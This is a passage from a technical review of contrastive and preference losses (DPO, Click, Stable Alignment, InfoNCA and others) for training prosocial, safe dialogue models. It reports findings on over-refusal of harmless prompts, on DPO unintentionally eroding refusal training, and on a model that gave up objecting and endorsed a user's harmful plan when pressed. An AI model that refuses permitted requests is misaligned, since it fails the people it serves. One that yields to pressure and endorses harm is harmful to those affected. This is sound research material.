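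| Full method | Prost | 40.4 / 42.6 / 17.0 | 30.0 / 46.8 / 23.2 |
| No first stage or n-pair loss | Prost | 19.9 / 48.3 / 31.8 | 20.4 / 25.4 / 54.2 |
| Full method | COSMO-3B | 35.2 / 41.5 / 23.3 | 33.5 / 35.8 / 30.7 |
| Full method | GPT-4 | 28.9 / 37.5 / 33.6 | 24.3 / 29.8 / 45.9 |

The first result is impressive for a model less than a tenth of Prost's size. The order reverses in the second row, where the workers clearly prefer Prost. But Prost was trained on ProsocialDialog and the weakened model was not, and some of the test items come from that dataset. The missing data alone, rather than the missing n-pair loss, could explain why the weakened model did worse. None of the four comparisons includes the T5 trained by SFT alone, which would have been the most informative baseline.

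Against COSMO-3B, the full method leads clearly in prosociality but barely overall. Das and Srihari describe the differences in these comparisons as statistically significant, but they cannot all be. An overall score of 33.5% to 30.7% is about 67 wins to 61, which could easily be chance, and the full method and Prost are nearly tied on respect, at 28.35% and 28.45%.

The lead may be partly due to the wording of the question. Workers chose the reply that "better implies that the other speaker should behave prosocially, ethically, and follow social norms", which favours replies that state a norm. The trained T5 answered the speaker with the extra twenty dollars, "It is good to be honest with a clerk", nearly copying the rule of thumb it had received. That reply would do well on the question, but few people would want to talk to a chatbot that answers this way.

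GPT-4, now an old model, was the strongest opponent. It had no special training for the task; its prompt gave it the speaker's remark and the social norm and asked for a one-sentence reply following the norm. Its small lead in prosociality could be chance, but it was far ahead on the other questions, with 78.7% to 8.3% on respect and 72.3% to 17.5% on coherence. Training had brought a very small model close to GPT-4 at conveying norms, but the small model was still much worse at holding a conversation.

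In a larger evaluation, with 400 items from each casual dataset and a kappa of 0.48, Das and Srihari again report positive results for their models. In one failure they describe, a speaker recommends that women use their long nails to gouge out eyes, and the trained model replies, "I don't think that's a good idea. Women are just as capable as men." Das and Srihari call this reply partly prosocial and suspect that its second sentence reflects a bias in the model. The sentence may also result from the reranking, because the classifier does not receive the remark being answered, and both sentences seem friendly without it.

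### Larger models and later work

Das and Srihari also applied the method to Flan-T5 and COSMO, each at about 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. In response to 500 ProsocialDialog remarks from the "needs intervention" class, the models gave fewer replies in that class after training. The Flan-T5 baseline had no fine-tuning on the dataset, so plain SFT might have produced the same improvement. COSMO had already been trained on ProsocialDialog and still improved, which is better evidence for the method, though the extra training and the reranking could also have helped.

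No one seems to have independently replicated any of these results. The closest later work is the triplet-based training of Simko and colleagues, which defends language models against attacks and does not use norm labels. Das and Srihari moved to other methods within months. In *UNIWIZ* (2024), they had the language model Claude 2.1 write 17,638 conversations in which an assistant keeps arguing against a user's bad intentions. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these with SFT, and then with direct preference optimisation, a loss on the probabilities of better and worse replies. On 300 problematic prompts, the SFT version won 57% to 43% against a Mistral trained on ProsocialDialog and a dataset of factual dialogue. Both models used SFT, so the test compares datasets rather than losses. The judge was Claude 2.1, which had also written the winner's training data.

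*UNIWIZ* also contains an example that the n-pair experiments could not have revealed because they included at most one previous turn. In it, COSMO-11B at first argued against a user's harmful plan, but its arguments weakened as the user persisted, and it eventually endorsed the plan.

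## Contrastive losses on the probability of a response

Some contrastive losses compare the probabilities that a model gives to a good reply and a bad one, so reducing the loss changes what the model is likely to write. These losses also work in decoder-only models. Das and Srihari's contrastive loss differs in that it does not directly train the decoder, which writes the reply.

### Unlikelihood training, CRINGE and Click

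Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019, at first to stop models from repeating themselves. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss for every token of a bad reply $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

The penalty pushes each token's score down in proportion to the token's current probability. The invented probabilities used earlier for "That's a good idea" were 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so "idea" is pushed down more than twice as hard as "good". About 40% of the total push falls on "That's" and "a", which the prosocial reply also needs.

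*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares each token of the bad reply with an alternative sampled from the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability. If $s^-$ and $s^+$ are the raw scores of the bad token and the alternative, the loss is $\log(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+))$. This is Sohn's n-pair loss with one negative, applied to a single token. The method depends on the model supplying good alternatives. In the reply about the clerk, comparing "good" with "bad" would improve the reply, but comparing it with "great" would not. Adolphs and colleagues then generate new replies with the trained model, label them with a classifier and train again on the larger dataset. With BlenderBot models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, this repeated version did best overall on tests of safety, contradiction and general conversation.

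Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, apply a margin loss to the whole reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Click}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \max\big(0,\; \gamma + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

In Click's test on toxic replies, the margin $\gamma$ was 20, so the loss reaches zero only when the good reply is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the bad one. The loss does not specify which tokens should account for this difference, so training can concentrate on the few that matter. The model writes 20 replies to each prompt, and a classifier sorts them into good and bad. Click then pairs each bad reply with the most likely good reply that is still less likely than the bad one. A good reply that is already more likely than the bad one does not need to be raised further. One that is much less likely may be clumsy or off-topic, and the model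 would then learn about fluency instead of toxicity.

The test used a BlenderBot model with 365 million parameters and prompts people had written to provoke unsafe replies. After SFT on non-toxic replies alone, the model gave at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts for 45.0% of prompts. The rate was 45.3% with unlikelihood training, 43.7% with CRINGE, 30.3% with DExperts and 8.4% with Click. When Click's pairs were chosen at random, its rate was 10.5%, so most of its gain does not depend on the pairing rule. A classifier trained on labels from the same dataset both selected the training pairs and counted the toxic replies, which favours Click. However, crowd workers also rated Click's replies less toxic than those of its competitors.

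### Stable Alignment

Click uses only yes-or-no labels because Zheng and colleagues expect a classifier's exact scores to carry more of its biases into the model. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings instead. Its method, Stable Alignment, collects the ratings from a simulation of three societies, each with 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid. The agents are copies of OpenAI language models, including GPT-4, and each keeps a memory of its earlier answers.

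One agent receives a question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, and drafts an answer that fits its earlier opinions. Nearby agents rate the draft and explain their ratings, and the agent then revises its answer. Observers, which are copies of ChatGPT without a memory, rate the answer from 1 to 7 before and after the revision. They rate how far it agrees with "shared social values", for which their prompt lists harmlessness, lack of bias, honesty and helpfulness as examples. The 9,662 questions came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and the simulation produced 169,000 training examples.

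Each training batch contains several answers to one question. Let $J_i$ be the SFT loss of answer $i$ and $r_i$ its rating. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\big(0,\; J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M\big)$$

A lower SFT loss means a higher probability, so each term requires the best answer's loss to be lower than another answer's by a margin. The margin is the difference between their ratings multiplied by a constant $M$. Suppose $M$ is 0.2 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The best answer has a loss of 2.0 and a rating of 7, and another answer has a loss of 2.5 and a rating of 2. The required margin is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, but the losses differ by only 0.5, so the penalty term is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The total loss is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. If the second answer had a rating of 5, the required margin would be 0.4 and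 the penalty would be zero.

An and colleagues' ranked-pair loss also widens its margins, but according to how far apart two replies are in rank, so the best and second-best replies get the same margin whether they are almost equally good or very different. Stable Alignment accounts for the size of the difference, but it compares every answer only with the best one.

Unlike the formula, the published pseudocode averages the differences over the answers before replacing negative values with zero, so an easy comparison can cancel a hard one. If two answers give differences of 0.5 and −0.9, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, while the pseudocode averages them to −0.2 and gives no penalty.

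Liu and colleagues call this loss Contrastive Preference Optimization. A later translation method has the same name but uses a different loss. Liu and colleagues use theirs in the first and third of three training stages. In the first, the model learns to prefer the best answers. In the second, it learns by SFT to write feedback on answers. In the third, it receives an instruction that includes a bad answer and learns to write feedback and a better answer.

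They trained Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA that follows instructions, and measured how often it favoured a socially acceptable answer over an unacceptable one. Moral Stories contains situations with a moral and an immoral action, and the part of ETHICS used here concerns duties. From the Moral Integrity Corpus they took as bad answers those labelled both unaligned and severe. All methods in the table trained on data from the simulation, and the figures are percentages:

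| Training | Moral Stories | Moral Integrity Corpus | ETHICS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the good answers | 47 | 54 | 51 |
| DPO | 63 | 61 | 57 |
| RRHF, a ranking loss | 74 | 67 | 63 |
| Stable Alignment, first stage only | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Stable Alignment, all stages | 78 | 73 | 65 |

If each question offers two answers, guessing would score 50%, so SFT taught the model almost nothing about choosing between them. Every method that also trained on bad answers did better. But Stable Alignment's particular contrastive loss does not explain its lead, because RRHF scored slightly higher than Stable Alignment's first stage on all three tests.

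These tests also reward the skill that contrastive losses train, scoring one given answer above another. The results differed when people rated answers that the models had written themselves, on a scale from 1 to 10. On 200 ordinary test questions, SFT scored 6.31, the first stage of Stable Alignment 6.43 and the full method 7.35. When the questions were turned into attacks by adding a bad answer to the instruction, the scores were 3.49, 6.27 and 8.23. The contrastive loss alone thus improved answers to the attacks much more than answers to ordinary questions. The full method's score on the attacks is probably partly due to the third stage, which trains on instructions of nearly the same form.

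The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Stable Alignment raised the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 from 6.21 to 7.49 on the ordinary questions, but the large version only from 7.33 to 7.55. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations with public language models may mostly reflect mainstream values. Those models generate the labels, so the labels reflect the norms of actual people only indirectly.

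### DPO as a contrast with one negative

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known loss of this family. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers train a reward model on human comparisons, then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The ideal result of this trade-off has a known form:

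$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one reply depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both replies answer the same conversation, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and give each reply the score $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The loss for a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ is

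$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\hat r(y^+))}{\exp(\hat r(y^+)) + \exp(\hat r(y^-))} = \log\big(1 + \exp(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+))\big)$$

This is Sohn's n-pair loss with one negative example. The score $\hat r$, which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began, replaces the dot product of two vectors.

"That's" and "a" have the same probability in both replies about the clerk, so they cancel from the difference. SFT would make these words more likely and unlikelihood training would make them less likely, while DPO acts on the choice between "bad" and "good" and on the words after it.

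DPO also scales each training step in proportion to $1/(1 + \exp(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)))$, which is 0.5 at the start and falls as $\hat r(y^+)$ rises relative to $\hat r(y^-)$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

### Many candidates at once

A developer with several rated replies to one remark can compare them all in a single softmax. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call their version InfoNCA:

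$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)} \, \log \frac{\exp(\hat r(y_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\hat r(y_j))}$$

The first fraction turns the ratings $r_i$ into target shares, and the second is the share that the model currently assigns to each reply. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best reply's target approaches one and the others approach zero. In this limit, the loss becomes the n-pair loss with $\hat r$ in place of the dot product, which is DPO when there are two replies.

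A larger $\alpha$ gives partial credit to replies that are good but not the best. In the invented example below, all three replies start with a model share of one third. Each slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to that reply's $\hat r$, so training makes a reply with a negative slope more likely relative to the others.

| Reply | Rating | Target, $\alpha$ near 0 | Slope | Target, $\alpha$ = 2 | Slope |
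| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That's a bad idea" | 7 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| "That's a terrible idea" | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| "That's a good idea" | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

When $\alpha$ is near zero, the loss lowers the probability of "terrible" as strongly as that of "good", but when $\alpha$ = 2 it barely changes the probability of "terrible". Setting $\alpha$ = 2 seems better for social-norm labels, where several replies are usually acceptable, provided that the ratings are reliable enough to separate a 6 from a 2.

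Chen and colleagues tested this on 64,000 instructions with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. When they kept the best answer and raised the total from two to four, the average benchmark score rose from 81.9 to 83.5 out of 100, so the extra lower-rated answers helped a little. InfoNCA won 56.9% of human comparisons against ordinary DPO, but a version of DPO that paired the best answer with each of the other three won 58.1%. The benefit here seems to come from using more negatives, not from putting them into one softmax.

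### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the preferred reply has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and training moves them to −50 and −60. The gap grows from 2 to 10, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37. Yet the preferred reply has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely, and the rejected reply about 66 million times less likely. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair.

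Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as a paraphrase of the preferred one. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single statement with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at the worst point in training, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

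The reason lies in the output vectors that score the next word. A training step moves the model's internal vector in the direction of the preferred word's output vector minus the rejected word's. Other words gain to the extent that they point that way. As a simplified example, let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 1), where the first entry reflects agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2), which points towards agreement, because "Never" is the stronger refusal. The dot products with this direction are 0 for "No", −5 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, a step of size 0.1 changes them to 0.76, 0.03 and 0.21. "No" has increased its lead over "Never", as the loss required, and "Yes" has gained from both. (The output vectors also change in training, which this example ignores.)

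Razin and colleagues then showed that the same effect can undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two answers per request. They then used DPO to train each model on its own answers to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results on new requests were similar. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the training aimed only at refusal.

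Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down one word raises the scores of all others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest word gains most. In the following invented case, the model is about to write the third word of "That's a … idea", and training pushes down only "wonderful":

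| Word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "good" | 0.60 | 0.683 |
| "bad" | 0.30 | 0.253 |
| "terrible" | 0.09 | 0.062 |
| "wonderful" (pushed down) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Training a model against an unsocial reply it rarely gave has made its most likely unsocial reply even more likely and both prosocial replies less likely. DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred reply, but this may not be enough to offset the effect.

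Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracking the probability of many kinds of replies. During SFT, the probability of rejected replies first rose, as Hong and colleagues had also found, and later fell. During DPO, nearly every reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones and their paraphrases. The exception was the text made up of the model's most likely token at each step, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. It rose faster than the preferred replies had during SFT.

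Their analysis favours taking negatives from the model's own output, as Click does, because the model is likely to produce them. Replies from a separate generator, such as Das and Srihari's, might be improbable enough to cause squeezing if used with DPO. But negatives from the model's own output can still cause problems. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the refusals came from the models themselves, and the problem arose because the two answers in a pair were too similar.

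### Do the remedies work?

Adding the SFT loss on the preferred reply penalises displacement directly. In the example with log-probabilities, the SFT loss rises by 10 while the DPO loss falls by 0.32, so the total loss rises if the SFT term has a weight above about 0.03. Stable Alignment already includes such a term. Its total loss can never be lower than the best answer's own loss, so in the worked case, where the total was 2.25, training cannot reduce the total and leave the best answer's loss above 2.25. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

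Chen and colleagues change the loss itself. Their NCA loss judges each reply against the reference model and not only against the other reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r(y^+)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(-\hat r(y^+)) + \log \sigma(-\hat r(y^-))\big]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. In the same example, this loss rises from 1.39 to 1.55 as DPO's falls. On a set of reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, DPO lowered the average of a fine-tuned Mixtral model from 56.3 to 50.1, and NCA raised it to 57.9. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA where good answers are rare and the model should stay close to them, and think DPO may suit tasks without a single right answer. Prosocial conversation mostly belongs to the latter, though an emergency may leave little room for variation.

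Ren and Sutherland first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse, with ChatGPT preferring its answers to those of an ordinary SFT model 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of the time with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Applying this method to norm labels would mean teaching a chatbot to write unsocial replies and relying on DPO to remove them. These tests measured general answer quality and did not examine that risk.

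Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score. If $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the internal vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of each reply, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

On general preference data, the preferred reply's probability fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other barely predicted the fall. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of that dataset. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled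 answers from many models caused no displacement, which suggests collecting pairs with more distinct replies rather than relying on filtering afterwards.

Later work mostly supports these two explanations without agreeing on a remedy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that when replies were independent, one training step raised the probability of the preferred reply, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected others. It suggests that "semantic spillover" between related replies may cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to rejected replies that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred one. DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce their effect enough, so the paper proposes pushing their probability down less strongly.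 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model trains on fresh samples of its own text, and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

Other papers change how the optimisation runs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimisation problem inside another. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model, because DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both replies towards zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and trains the model to avoid them. So many alternatives suggest that adding an SFT term or a filter has not solved the problem, and *A Zeroth-Order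 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue in September 2026.

Filtering is a particular problem for norm training because it may remove pairs that isolate the word that decides whether a reply is prosocial. "That's a bad idea" and "That's a good idea" differ only in that word. Because they share their first two words, three of the four vectors in each CHES sum are identical, and the pair would probably score high enough for the filter to remove it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues more generally that similar pairs may carry useful information even when a margin-based loss cannot use them safely. Its method instead searches for small changes to the model that make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, which would rule out displacement for that pair.

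## Supervised fine-tuning for safety, with and without a contrastive stage

A contrastive loss is worth adding only if plain SFT does worse on comparable data. Das and Srihari's experiments don't show whether it does, because their SFT baseline lacked the rules of thumb and the reranking as well as the contrastive loss. Models trained by SFT alone show how well imitation works by itself, and one 2026 experiment adds a contrastive stage to an otherwise unchanged SFT recipe.

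### Prosocial replies by imitation

Kim and colleagues trained their chatbot Prost by SFT alone. Their dataset, ProsocialDialog, is full of objections, unlike existing dialogue datasets, which consist mostly of agreeable talk. They warn that a model trained only on ProsocialDialog may become too negative, so they mixed it with six datasets of ordinary conversation.

Crowd workers compared Prost with two OpenAI models on 400 test items from ProsocialDialog. They judged Prost more prosocial than GPT-3 in 63.4% of cases and less prosocial in 9.3%. Against Instruct GPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 51.9% and 11.9%. Prost had an advantage because it was trained on the dataset, while the other two models were only prompted.

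The test on toxic Reddit remarks is fairer, since none of the models had trained on them. BlenderBot, which starts from the same pretrained model as Prost, agreed with 24.2% of the remarks. Prost agreed with 7.3%, or 4.6% when it wrote a rule of thumb first. Imitating good replies can thus teach a model to endorse toxic remarks less often. Instruct GPT-3 agreed with 6.7%, but it disagreed with only 3.3% and stayed neutral on the rest, and a speaker might take neutrality as acceptance.

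Some of this improvement requires no training of the chatbot. Kim and colleagues put rules of thumb from Canary, their safety model, into GPT-3's prompt. Workers preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as those written without rules. With the rules, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and beat it on prosociality.

Fine-tuning examples can also show someone making a mistake and repairing it. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them the speakers follow a social norm, in another third someone breaks one, and in the rest someone breaks one and then makes up for it. The most common repair in the English dialogues is an explanation, then an apology, then an offer to compensate, while speakers in the Korean dialogues most often begin with empathy.

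NormGenesis tested its dialogues by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of all three dialogue types and another on NormDial, an older dataset of dialogues with norm labels. Both models then continued 100 problematic conversations from ProsocialDialog for five turns. In blind comparisons, people preferred the model trained on NormGenesis in 82% of cases.

The repair dialogues may explain only part of the NormGenesis model's advantage, because the two datasets differ in other ways. In a separate test, the researchers trained both models only on dialogues in which people follow norms. An automatic judge still preferred the NormGenesis model in 65% of English comparisons, though these used ordinary conversations instead of problematic ones. A fair test would train models on the same dataset with and without the repair dialogues. Also, if the model wrote both speakers' lines in the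 five-turn format, it could please the judges by having the offender apologise, but a chatbot cannot apologise on its user's behalf.

### A small share of refusals

Most work on safety training concerns requests for harmful help, where a refusal is usually an acceptable reply. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) mixed safe replies to such requests into ordinary instruction data. Adding a few hundred examples, or 3%, made LLaMA models substantially safer with little loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models also refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a problem now known as over-refusal.

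*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) repeated this recipe with Llama 2 7B and varied the number of safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones. A separate model scored the harm in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The last column gives the share of disguised harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Safety examples added | Average harm score | Unsafe answers to disguised requests (%) |
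| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.37 | not given |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1 |

The first 250 examples, about 1.2% of the training data, account for nearly four fifths of the fall in harm. Spreading 150 refusals evenly over different kinds of harm also helped, giving a score of 1.19 instead of 1.48.

Pham and colleagues also compared types of safety example by adding 50 of one type at a time. Plain refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than safe replies that engaged with the request. This result fits poorly with prosocial dialogue, where engaging is the goal, but refusals naturally score low on harm because they can hardly contain anything harmful.

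### Learning from unsafe replies

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) introduce toxicity-avoiding SFT (TA-SFT), which uses only unsafe replies as safety data. They chose these because a model without safety training produces them for free, whereas safe replies cost money to collect. They first fine-tune a model on ordinary instructions, give it toxic prompts and keep up to 1,000 of its harmful replies. They then train the original model on 20,000 ordinary examples with the SFT loss and on the harmful replies with a penalty.

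The penalty uses the model's token embeddings. Let $\hat e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length one. For a harmful reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \Big\lVert \hat e_{y_t} - \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \hat e_v \Big\rVert^2$$

The inner sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions for the next token. Lowering the loss moves this average away from the harmful token, so words with similar meanings also become less likely. The name comes from the earth mover's distance, the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Lu and colleagues use the formula above as a lower bound on that distance because the exact value can be slow to compute. The bound seems unnecessary because their target puts all its probability on one token, so the exact distance is the average distance of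 the model's predictions from that token.

In an invented example, the harmful reply is "That's a good idea", and the model is about to predict the third word. As before, training lowers a word's score if the slope for that word is positive.

| Third word | Embedding | Probability | Slope of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "good" (in the harmful reply) | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.162 |
| "great" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.2 | 0.035 |
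| "bad" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.029 |
| "question" | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.168 |

Unlikelihood training would lower only "good" and raise the other three words equally. The semantic penalty also lowers "great", as intended. But "bad" gains little because its embedding is close to that of "good", as is common for antonyms. Most of the gain goes to the unrelated word "question". This kind of penalty should therefore be better at steering a model away from a harmful subject than at reversing its judgment of a plan.

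The semantic penalty works well for harmful subjects. Lu and colleagues tested Llama 7B on 518 toxic prompts. After training with this penalty on 100 harmful replies, the model gave 5 harmful answers, compared with 55 with a penalty on likelihood alone and 80 after SFT on 100 safe replies. With 1,000 training examples, the counts were 0, 0 and 14. The semantic penalty did not lower the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

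These models also began to refuse harmless requests, although their safety data contained no refusals. Lu and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process?" When they plotted refusals of these prompts against safety throughout training, both penalties and SFT with safe replies followed the same curve. Learning from bad replies therefore needed less data but gave no better balance between safety and over-refusal. They then added 3,335 harmless-looking prompts with good answers, which made the models less safe. When they strengthened the penalty to compensate, the models gave some answers in languages other than English.

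### Why refusals spread

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which has the same first author as the TA-SFT work, traces over-refusal to how training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. The gradient of a score lists, for each parameter, how much the score would change if that parameter increased slightly. If two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that makes the model refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

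In a simplified example, a model has two parameters, and the gradient of its refusal score is (3, 1) for a toxic prompt, (3, −1) for the question about the Python process and (0, 2) for an ordinary question. A training step on the toxic prompt moves the parameters by 0.1 times that prompt's gradient, or (0.3, 0.1). This raises the refusal score by 1.0 for the toxic prompt, 0.8 for the Python question and 0.2 for the ordinary question. If earlier training had changed the Python question's gradient to (1, −2), the same step would have raised the refusal score for that question by only 0.1.

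In a real model, the comparison covers the scores of many possible tokens. The researchers looked only at the first token of the reply, because it largely determines whether the model refuses. They measured gradient similarity during SFT for 25 toxic, 25 harmless-looking and 25 ordinary prompts. Toxic and harmless-looking prompts had similar gradients from the start, and SFT barely changed that.

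### A contrastive stage before SFT

The proposed remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement, teaches the model to separate harmless prompts from toxic ones before it learns to refuse. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts. Two prompts of the same kind form a positive pair, and two of different kinds form a negative pair. The contrastive loss acts on the model's internal vectors at a middle layer (the 13th in Qwen2.5 and the 15th in Llama 3), and all later layers stay frozen. The model then undergoes ordinary SFT on 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals of other toxic prompts.

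The researchers use Circle loss, which its developers tested on tasks such as face recognition. *Circle Loss* (2020) argues that each similarity should get a push that depends on how far it is from its target. For one prompt with similarities $s^+_i$ to prompts of the same kind and $s^-_j$ to prompts of the other kind, the version used here is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{circle}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i \exp\big(\gamma\, \alpha^+_i\, (0.75 - s^+_i)\big) \sum_j \exp\big(\gamma\, \alpha^-_j\, (s^-_j - 0.25)\big)\Big)$$

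The weights are $\alpha^+_i = \max(0,\, 0.75 - s^+_i)$ and $\alpha^-_j = \max(0,\, s^-_j - 0.25)$, and the scale $\gamma$ is 16. If a toxic prompt has a cosine of 0.6 with another toxic prompt and 0.9 with the Python question, the weights are 0.15 and 0.65, and the loss is 7.12. If the cosine with the Python question falls to 0.5, its weight drops to 0.25 and the loss to 1.59. At 0.25 the weight reaches zero, and the loss stops pushing the two prompts apart. A triplet loss with a margin of 0.2 would push them apart equally hard at 0.9 and at 0.5.

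Separating the vectors does not automatically separate the gradients, so the researchers prove that the gradient similarity of two prompts is at most a constant times a weighted product of their vectors, plus a small error. The proof assumes that the later layers respond to small changes within fixed limits and hardly change in the contrastive stage. It also assumes that the gradients of the earlier layers are nearly a linear function of the vectors, and that the quantities involved stay bounded.

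One step of the proof is wrong because it requires the product of two gradients' lengths to be at most their inner product, apart from a small error. In fact, the inner product is at most the product of the lengths. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product of the lengths is 1 and the inner product is 0. Freezing the later layers does not remove their influence unless they also stay frozen during SFT, which the published settings do not require.

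Measurements support the idea better than the proof does. The gradient similarity between toxic and harmless-looking prompts was much lower after the contrastive stage. However, the harmless-looking prompts came from XSTest, and the model had just trained on all 250 of them, so results on other prompts are the more important test.

### What the contrastive stage adds

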